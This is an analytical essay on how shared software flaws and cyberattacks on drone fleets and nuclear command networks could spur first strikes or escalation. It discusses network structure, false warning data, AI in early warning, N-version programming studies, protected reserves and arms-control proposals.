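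An attacker's code can also spread further than intended, because attackers usually cannot test it on the real network and may not know everything connected to it. The attack on Viasat's modems, for example, cut off remote contact with wind turbines in Germany. Physically isolating the nuclear network helps but does not guarantee safety. Uniform software increases the risk, because if a missile crew's computer runs the same program as the drones, it has the same flaw that the code was written to exploit.

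Acton's third case is an operation by someone outside the dispute. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. Several countries may be spying on the owner's nuclear forces at any time, and the owner could find one of their programs in the same week that its drones fail. Doubt about who planted it might soften the owner's response, but investigators need time to identify a hacker and would have little during a crisis.

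An owner can also make this kind of mistake when nobody has hacked anything. If its leaders think they would probably miss a cyberattack, they can believe one is under way without any sign of it. A false missile warning is disproved when no missiles arrive, but nothing similar ends a suspicion of hacking. Acton suggests that operators may blame hackers for a breakdown if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. In GAO's tests, operators made the opposite mistake and took real attacks for routine crashes.

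Acton doubts that hackers could permanently switch off a nuclear command system. States have several ways to send orders, some of which may not need computers, so he expects a cyberattack to be at best a "pause button" that delays some of the weapons. Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their own country is. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems were isolated and probably not vulnerable. Another called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" of all the non-nuclear threats.

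Precautions against hacking can make an unauthorised launch more likely. A state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its warheads, in case hackers use them against the state. It might also delegate launch authority in advance to officers who can fire without electronic communications. There are many such officers, most of them junior, and each one given this authority adds to the risk.

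### Hubs, links and nuclear use

Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, published in March 2026, that researchers have overlooked how the networks are structured. She treats sensors, weapons and command posts as nodes joined by links, and calls a node with many links a hub. She draws on percolation theory, which studies how networks hold together as they lose nodes or links.

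A standard result from that theory shows why structure matters. In a large network whose nodes are joined at random, with an average of *k* links each, the fraction of nodes that can fail at random before the network breaks into fragments is

1 − 1/k.

The network can lose three quarters of its nodes with four links per node, but only half with two. But if a hundred radars report to a single centre, losing that centre stops the whole warning system even though every radar still works.

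Hackers choose their targets deliberately, though. In 2000, the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed that networks like the internet, which Schneider gives as an example of a resilient network, quickly break into disconnected pieces when an attacker removes the best-connected nodes. A nuclear network therefore needs many nodes, and no small group of them can be much more important than the rest.

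Governments still have reasons to build hubs, because centralised networks are cheaper and faster and make it easier to ensure that only the right people can order a launch. Schneider predicts which kind of nuclear use each network makes most likely, based on whether it is centralised and whether it is shared.

| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
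| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but slowest and most expensive |

Deliberate nuclear use depends on the attacker being certain of what it would gain. An attacker that can see a single nuclear hub, separate from everything else, knows what disabling it would achieve and may plan a first strike on it. If the hub also serves conventional forces, an enemy may attack it in a conventional war and make its owner fear a nuclear war it had not expected. A dense shared network has no single tempting target, but it can be so complex that it behaves in ways its operators don't expect. An operator who misunderstands a fault might then cause a launch that no leader has chosen.

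These are predictions from theory, which Schneider does not test against a set of real networks. They also assume that separate nodes fail separately, which may not hold for nodes that run the same software. A uniform force can therefore have the layout of a network in the table's right-hand column but behave like one in the left-hand column. Schneider touches on this in a note, warning that buying many sensors from one supplier could create weaknesses across several intelligence missions.

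Her analysis is reassuring where sensors and weapons vary. A hacker would have to disable a large share of the satellites, aircraft and ground stations to blind a modern warning network, and each type would require its own exploit and means of access.

Schneider worries more about weapons than sensors because there are fewer of them, and because different missiles may use the same chips or satellite navigation. A state that had secretly tampered with such a chip years earlier might believe it could strike first without fear of retaliation. There are even fewer command posts, since governments limit who can order a launch. Schneider considers them the hardest targets, because getting into one would require access to guarded cables or encrypted signals, and also some of the most dangerous.

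### False data and false alarms

Schneider thinks that hackers are more likely to corrupt data than to shut anything down. If they shut down a data centre by attacking its power or cooling, the outage might last only until the back-up started, so the attacker would have to strike at once. False data can mislead operators while every machine appears to be working normally. Sending it through one satellite would achieve little, because the computers that compare many sensors can discard a report that doesn't match the others. But hackers who inserted it at the centre that combines the reports could change what everyone sees, and once operators discovered the false data, they might distrust true reports too.

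She calls different attacks the most dangerous at different points in the article, including tampering with weapons, reaching a command post and corrupting data. The first two would do the most damage if they worked, but she thinks a state is more likely to be able to corrupt data. No hacker is publicly known to have corrupted nuclear warning data, but accidents have had much the same effect.

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. In both cases officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted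 that a real attack would be so small and reported a malfunction. In January 1995 Russian officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile and alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who waited instead of ordering a launch.

Schneider concludes from these incidents and her wargames that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, particularly when they suspect hacking. This is good evidence against the idea that one bad signal starts a war, but weaker evidence that nobody will ever act on one. Even if officials fired in response to one alarm in five, there would be a 41 per cent chance of all four alarms ending peacefully. None of the four occurred during a war in which the country had just lost its drones and air defences. Petrov found an attack by five missiles implausible, but he might have judged differently if bombs had been falling on Soviet airfields.

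The two American incidents also show the value of a second source of information. Officers in 1979 and 1980 could trust the satellite and radar data because it had not passed through the computer that gave the false warning. Two warning systems with the same software would be a weaker check, much as a second identical flight computer adds little safety to a drone.

### How far AI had entered nuclear command by 2026

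Most of the publicly described AI in nuclear networks helps to gather and sort information. Schneider describes American intelligence systems that apply machine learning to data from many sensors to look for missiles or signs of an attack. Such software can make warning more reliable by filling gaps when some sensors are not working. But it may also run all the reports through one model, in which case an officer who checks the satellite report against the radar report is not getting independent confirmation, because both depend on the same model.

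No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to let an AI model order a launch. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which used an older kind of automation, left the last step to a person. In 2022 the United States promised to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Under both commitments, software could still filter the reports a president sees, or give a confident but wrong answer a few minutes before he has to decide.

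Outsiders cannot tell how well these systems work. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of the rules for testing American nuclear weapons and their command system, notes that the performance figures are classified. It finds that the rules do not provide the measures needed to judge the reliability of AI or of a system under cyberattack, and that the existing methods may overstate how well the command system would do in a war. There are also no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack for an AI warning model to learn from, so engineers have to train and test it on simulations. A mistake in the simulation could then pass into every centre that uses the model.

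In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider warns that the risk of manipulated data will grow as AI spreads through these intelligence networks. This risk is the clearest connection with automated conventional forces. A model that finds tanks for drones can also be trained to find missile trucks, and a state might reasonably use one version for both. An enemy that learned to fool the model on the battlefield would also have learned something about fooling the nuclear forces.

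### When only nuclear weapons are left

An exploit that grounded the owner's drones could raise the nuclear danger even if its nuclear missiles had their own satellites, radars and command posts. The owner might lose the strait and then much more, and the missiles would be its only remaining strong force. Its leaders could threaten to use them unless the rival stopped.

The United States relied on a similar threat for much of the Cold War, when it expected Soviet forces to overrun NATO's armies in Europe quickly. Acton sees a milder version of this reliance in the Baltic states. NATO keeps few troops there and plans to send more if Russia attacks, and this increases the role of nuclear weapons in their defence. A state that defended such a border mainly with drones would come to depend on its nuclear weapons much faster if all the drones failed at the start of a war.

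The nuclear law North Korea published in September 2022 allows a nuclear strike if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is "on the horizon", or if they need to take "the initiative in war". The attack need not be nuclear. Another provision calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system for the nuclear forces. North Korea has not publicly explained how it would recognise such an attack, or whether hacking would count. An enemy that meant only to disrupt its air defences could not be sure of avoiding a nuclear strike.

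The law also serves as a threat, so Kim Jong Un has good reason to make it sound as broad as possible. He might not carry it out, because the United States could destroy his government in return. The owner across the strait has the same problem, since it would have to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it would risk its own cities over an area of water. Losing conventional forces makes a country more likely to threaten nuclear use, but does not necessarily make the threat believable. Acton accepts that weaknesses in conventional forces could make nuclear use more credible, but considers them less dangerous than interference with nuclear forces and their command systems.

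### China and the value of ambiguity

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, a 2017 study, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge brought many of these concerns together. American forces in a war over Taiwan would probably attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command networks, some of which China might also need for nuclear retaliation. Talmadge argued that Chinese leaders could reasonably fear losing their nuclear weapons and respond with limited nuclear use, despite China's pledge never to use them first. Their response would depend largely on the physical damage and on what they already believed about American aims.

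She also thought China probably saw an advantage in the arrangement, because fear of hitting something nuclear might keep the United States out of the war. Some Chinese statements fit that view. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review* (2021) reports that Chinese experts and retired officials said conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces could or should justify a nuclear response. Some Chinese participants in talks with Americans suggested that the uncertainty was deliberate and meant to strengthen deterrence.

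David Logan, who studies China's missile forces, doubts that the sharing between nuclear and conventional forces began as a strategy. In The China Story's *China's Missile Forces*, he summarises his research, which found only moderate entanglement in China's land-based missiles. Nuclear and conventional units seem to have separate lines of command, although military authors look forward to closer integration. Chinese analysts focus on efficiency and say little about the risk of escalation. An officer at China's National Defense University, for example, praised the "resource savings" from missiles that can carry either warhead.

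Even if Logan is right, the situation is not safe. If American planners think that China mixed its forces on purpose, they may assume that Beijing has prepared for an accidental strike on a nuclear missile and take greater risks. If Beijing has never considered the problem, it may assume the worst when such a strike happens. Acton and colleagues, two of whom are Chinese, found that officials in both China and Russia generally dismiss inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They also suggest that China may not want to separate its forces, because the mixture helps to deter attacks on the conventional ones. China could keep them mixed for that reason, even though it first mixed them to save money.

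China's forces have changed quickly in the several years since Logan's research. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has more nuclear weapons, and more types of them, than ever before, and has continued to develop three new missile silo fields. A larger force is harder to destroy, which should make its leaders less anxious about any single strike. But Saunders (2021) told the same congressional commission that better warning systems could let China plan to launch its missiles before incoming ones arrived. Acton thought China would be more likely to adopt such a policy during a crisis than in normal times. False data in a warning centre would matter far more to a state that planned to fire on warning than to one that planned to wait until the incoming missiles exploded.

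The argument that sharing deters attack has some force in the strait too. In the earlier calculation, the rival valued the strait at 10 and expected to lose 100 if an attack failed. If it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of provoking one is an expected loss of 10, which cancels the whole gain from a successful attack. A rival that knew the drones and the nuclear missiles depended on the same data centre might leave both alone.

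A rival can take the links between automated and nuclear forces into account only if it knows about them. China can publicly display a missile that carries either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but the owner of an automated force cannot so easily reveal which server, satellite channel or piece of software its drones share with its missile crews, because that would tell hackers where to look. The rival may therefore not realize that its exploit can reach the nuclear network until the missile trucks start to leave their garrison.

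## Ways to reduce the incentive to strike first

The owner can arrange its forces so that an exploit would achieve less, even though it cannot safely tell its rival which servers its drones share with its missile crews. A useful measure can remove the shared flaw, make the rival doubt that its exploit will work, reduce what the rival gains if it does work, or give the owner's generals less reason to act early. Some measures help in one of these ways but do harm in another.

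### Separately written software

An obvious remedy for a shared flaw is to use several programs written by separate teams, an approach engineers have discussed since the late 1970s as N-version programming. The programs run side by side on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each student's program had to examine simulated radar points, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work among themselves. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and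 Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some were simple gaps in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these.

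The subjects were students working on a small problem. But every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so one teacher's habits do not explain the result. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

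Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from five families of coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of faulty programs from different families, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points would fit inside a given circle. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A defence ministry could now order five versions of a flight program cheaply from five AI systems, but several versions might contain the same mistake.

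A rival planning a disarming strike needs an input that defeats nearly all of the programs flying the owner's drones. In Knight and Leveson's million tests, no input defeated more than eight of the 27 programs. If each program had flown an equal share of a drone fleet, the worst of those inputs would have affected about 30 per cent of it. Variety therefore limited the damage in this experiment, even though the programs' failures were not independent. An enemy would search for bad inputs instead of drawing them at random, so it might find one that defeats more programs.

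The owner also has to decide where to put the different versions. It could install three in every drone and let them vote. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, although discarding one very bad program would by itself have cut the average to about 173. Voting works well against rare accidents. Against a rival that can defeat each version with a probability of 0.8, it makes matters worse, because defeating any two of the three is enough to stop every drone:

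3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.90.

If the owner instead gives each version to a third of the drones, the rival must defeat all three to stop the fleet, and its chance of doing so falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51.

### Parts that different drones have in common

Dividing the force into four independent types reduced the rival's chance of disarming the owner from 0.8 to 0.41. Now suppose there is an even chance that the rival can attack all four through a common component, such as a radio chip, and that this attack works with a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it has to attack the types separately. Its chance of disabling all four is then

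0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.60.

In the earlier comparison of striking with waiting, the rival attacked the force of four types only if it valued waiting below about −55. With the common component, it attacks once that value falls below about −33, so war can start with much less fear.

Adding more types helps only up to a point. With ten, the rival's chance is still 0.45, and no number of types can bring it below 0.40. If the owner keeps ten types but halves the chance of an attack through the common component, the rival's chance falls to 0.28. Once the owner has several types, it gains more by finding and replacing common parts than by buying another type of drone. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the design to remove them.

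The owner cannot expect to prove that it has found every weakness its forces share. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. The owner can still list the chips, code libraries and services its forces share, though such a list is less satisfying than a measured probability.

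Variety also makes the rival less confident, because the rival probably needs a separate exploit for each type, and all of them must work on the same day. If it needs four exploits and each independently has a 0.9 chance of still working next year, the chance that all four will work is 0.66. On the rare occasions when all four do work, however, the rival could strike sooner, because in Axelrod and Iliev's model the holder of a more perishable exploit acts sooner.

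### The price of variety

Shape of Code estimates that writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, although AI has made each version far cheaper. AI has done less to reduce the cost of keeping four kinds of drone in service. Each kind needs its own spare parts, manuals and security tests, and a mechanic who knows one may be unable to repair another. In a war, drones would sit idle because the parts on hand fit a different model.

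More code also gives the rival more to attack. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of holding a working exploit against any one program. If the owner uses a single program, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the whole force. If it uses four independent programs, the rival has a 76 per cent chance of being able to exploit at least one, but less than a 1 per cent chance of being able to exploit all four. The average loss is 30 per cent of the force in both cases.

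That comparison assumes the owner defends four programs as well as it would defend one. If it divides the same security staff among them, the rival's chance of defeating each one might rise to 50 per cent. The owner would then lose half its force on average, but the chance of losing all of it would be only 6 per cent. An owner that expects a long war of attrition may prefer one program that it can defend well. An owner that mainly fears being disarmed suddenly should accept more frequent damage for a much lower risk of losing its whole force.

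The Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence secretary, compared network security to building codes in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It recommended that all networks meet the same minimum standards but not be identical. Common standards let inspectors use the same checks everywhere without forcing every unit to run the same program, though a mistake in the standard could still affect every unit.

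### A reserve that does not share the flaw

After an 18-month study, the board's task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work against the most capable attackers. In exercises, small teams using tools from the internet had disrupted forces so badly that organisers usually had to restart without the hacking. Protecting every system against the best hackers was neither feasible nor affordable, so the task force proposed to protect a small part of the conventional force extremely well.

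For example, it suggested picking 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds. These would be kept isolated from the rest of the force and have no other role. Without the usual supporting networks, they would be slightly less capable in ordinary times but far more capable than the other aircraft during a cyberattack. The reserve would also include submarines with long-range cruise missiles. The aim was to let a president respond to a catastrophic cyberattack without using nuclear weapons.

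This measure leaves the flaw in place and reduces what the rival can gain by using it. The size of reserve needed depends on how frightened the rival is. In the earlier example, it valued the strait at 10 and expected to lose 100 if all 1,000 of the owner's drones survived to retaliate, or 0.1 for each drone. Suppose its exploit stops every drone outside a reserve of *R*, and it still takes the strait. A successful strike is then worth 10 − 0.1*R*, and the whole gamble is worth

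p(10 − 0.1R) − (1 − p)100,

where *p* is the chance that the exploit works. The rival waits unless this is more than the value of waiting, *V*.

| Value of waiting (V) | Reserve needed if p = 0.8 | Reserve needed if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 drones |
| −30 | 225 drones | 400 drones |
| −60 | 600 drones | 700 drones |

A modest reserve deters a rival that expects peace, even one certain that its exploit would work. Deterring a very frightened rival would take most of the force. Twenty aircraft from a fleet of 400 would be 5 per cent, the same share as only 50 of the owner's drones. The Defense Science Board's proposal makes more sense when damage is counted, because a bomber or submarine can do much more harm than a small drone. Four submarines at sea could carry more than 600 cruise missiles. If each weapon in the owner's reserve did ten times as much damage as a drone, 40 would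 replace the 400 drones in the table.

An even smaller reserve might be enough if it were defensive. A few air-defence batteries with different software and trained crews might keep the rival's bombers away from the airfields until the drones could fly again. The rival would then have started a war without winning the strait, and would face most of the owner's original force. The batteries cannot attack the rival's territory, so they should add little to its fear of a first strike.

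The rival must also believe that the reserve exists and will work. A reserve kept secret could save the owner after an attack, but it would not prevent one. The owner could announce an exercise, switch off its main network for a day and fly the reserve while the rival's satellites watched. That would reveal much less than demonstrating an exploit. The exercise would not prove that the rival has no exploit against the reserve, but the rival would need a second one, for machines it rarely sees in use. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013) similarly argued, in discussing the Defense Science Board's proposals, that forces able to survive a cyber first strike would deter more effectively.

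Keeping the reserve separate for years may be harder than creating it. A commander short of drones will want to borrow some, and each connection to the main network makes it easier for code to spread. Isolation also slows updates, since a technician has to visit each battery to install them.

### Returning control to people

Manual control offers another kind of reserve. Going by the estimate Steckler reports, 1,000 drones flown by hand would achieve about as many hits as 200 with AI-assisted navigation. That is close to the 225 listed in the table as needed to deter a moderately frightened rival with a 0.8 chance of success.

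Varying the navigation software across a force helps only if the flaw is in that software and not in the flight controller or the radio. Crewed aircraft and air-defence crews who can work without the network offer better protection, if their equipment uses different computers from the automated systems. The crews also need regular practice without the software, which costs money and makes a force look less efficient in peacetime.

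The Defense Science Board's list of protected equipment includes simplified operating systems for use in war. A smaller program should contain fewer errors, and an enemy has less chance to study it if it stays off in peacetime. Keeping it off also leaves the owner's crews less familiar with it, but practising with it every month would give the enemy more chances to collect information about it.

Fallbacks also give the owner less reason to strike early or delegate authority to do so, because generals who still have a few hundred usable weapons after a failure can take time to investigate. Unlike an agreement with the rival, a manual fallback remains useful when the failure comes from a bad update or a broken commercial service.

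### Separate networks for nuclear weapons

Giving nuclear forces their own satellites, data centres and radios would make it less likely that an attack on drones also affected the missiles. But *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that an attacker can then be surer which network it is hitting. The safest design, a separate network with many small centres, is also the slowest and most expensive.

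For states that cannot afford this, the article suggests protecting a few centres as strongly as possible. This costs less, but governments would have trouble proving that the defences could keep out a skilled attacker. The approach is especially risky for a small nuclear power, because losing one centre could put most of its force out of action.

It may not be possible to separate the nuclear and conventional networks completely. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has delivery systems that can carry either kind of weapon, and each is a possible point of contact between the two networks. He also suggests that commanders could stop tracking mobile missiles after dispersal if they do not need the positions, which would leave hackers less information to steal. The United States already does something similar with its missile submarines, whose locations on patrol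 only their crews know.

The Defense Science Board's plan shows how cost concerns can undermine the separation of nuclear and conventional forces. The board wanted no aircraft in the reserve to have both missions, but it proposed sending the reserve's orders over the nuclear "thin line", the communications meant to survive a nuclear attack. Using existing links would save money, but it would also give an enemy trying to stop the conventional reserve a reason to attack the channel that carries nuclear orders.

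Separate networks might make a conventional strike on their owner more attractive. If a rival would gain 10 by taking the strait, a 1-in-100 chance of a nuclear reply that would do it 1,000 in damage cancels the gain. If separate networks cut that chance to 1 in 1,000, the rival's expected loss falls to 1, leaving it an expected net gain of 9. The owner may still want separate networks, because a nuclear war would be far worse than losing the strait, but it should build up its conventional reserve at the same time.

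### Restraint and promises

Governments can make their own hacking less dangerous without waiting for an agreement. Acton proposes that a president or prime minister personally approve any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. Planners would have to offer at least two options, including one that left those systems alone. Experts on the other country's leadership would join the discussion, since the hackers who plan an operation are not usually trained to predict how that country would react if it discovered the operation. Acton admits that officials would have trouble deciding which operations need this scrutiny, and that they might give too little weight to a small chance of catastrophe when the military benefit is obvious.

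Such rules help most with spying and accidental spread. They do little to restrain a leader who wants to disarm an opponent, because that leader both decides whether to go to war and approves the hacking.

States could also promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. They would first have to decide how to treat satellites and data centres that also serve conventional forces. Inspectors could not verify the promise the way they count missiles, but Acton thinks states might keep it for fear that the target would detect an intrusion and respond in kind. The threat of retaliation is weaker if the target cannot tell who was responsible, and it is dangerous if the target retaliates against the wrong country.

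Some evidence suggests that promises about hacking can work. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. Three years later, American counter-intelligence officials reported less Chinese activity than before the agreement, most of it against defence contractors and technology or communications firms. Acton concludes that China largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. A promise not to hack nuclear command networks might be harder to check, because hidden code might leave no sign until someone used it, whereas stolen designs can turn up in a competitor's products.

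A broader promise to leave conventional weapons alone seems much less likely to last. Armed forces regard drones and air defences as legitimate targets in war, and few would give up a way to disable them that might save their own pilots. The pledges Acton describes could keep a crisis in the strait from becoming a nuclear one, but the rival would still be tempted to ground the drones.

### Why states cannot count exploits

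A treaty that limited exploits would be harder to verify than one that limited missiles. An exploit can be copied in seconds and stored almost anywhere, so a state that deleted one in front of inspectors could keep another copy. The state also could not prove that its engineers no longer knew how the exploit worked.

Two states cannot easily agree to give up exploits the way they once agreed to cut missiles. Disclosing an exploit reveals what the other side needs to repair, so the state that discloses its list first may lose the use of every exploit on it before the other state has given up any.

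Disclosing a flaw is an effective way to make an exploit useless, if the exploit's holder is willing. Two enemies' drones may share a flaw if they use the same processor, as some Russian and Ukrainian drones do. Either side could report the flaw to the manufacturer and have both sides' drones repaired. A state that could quietly protect its own drones first would have less reason to report it.

### Proposals and crisis channels in 2026

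In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (*Arms Control Today*), Kimball (2026) proposes steps that depend less on revealing weapons. The major nuclear powers would formally commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their engineers would discuss automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Governments would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and declare that their nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Their armed forces would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices.

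Human control has the most support. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as a sign of growing consensus. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to account. Abandoning prompt retaliation would better protect leaders from false data by giving them time to check a report against other evidence. The owner across the strait could safely wait only if enough of its missiles would survive an attack.

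A declaration that nuclear weapons deter only nuclear attack could calm a crisis in the strait after the drones failed, but a rival that believed it would have one less reason not to ground them. Audits would be valuable but very difficult to arrange, since the auditors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world. Kimball offers a political programme whose parts have been tested little, if at all, in practice.

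He also called for talks on nuclear risks and military AI at the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. After the summit, on 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 7 October the arrangement was less than two weeks old, so it had not been tested in a crisis. Acton argues that modest beginnings can be valuable, because the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis was the first step in a halting process that eventually let each inspect the other's nuclear forces.

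Suppose the owner and its rival had a similar channel that covered military software. If a hundred drones stopped responding, the owner could ask whether the rival was responsible. The rival would say no whether it was innocent or about to attack, so the owner would learn almost nothing from the denial alone. The channel would be more useful if the rival could add evidence, such as a report that the same commercial component had failed in its own drones. The rival could also warn the owner if one of the rival's hacking operations had accidentally spread to the missile network.

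The most convincing evidence of whether a rival plans to strike first would be the position of its aircraft and ships. An exploit that grounds drones for a day or two is of limited use unless bombers or troops arrive in that time. States cannot count each other's exploits, but they can watch airfields and ports. They could also agree to keep certain forces away from the strait or to announce large exercises in advance. If the bombers needed three days to assemble, the drones might be flying again before the bombers arrived. A rival with enough long-range missiles could attack without moving any forces, so the drones' owner would still need weapons that do not share the flaw.
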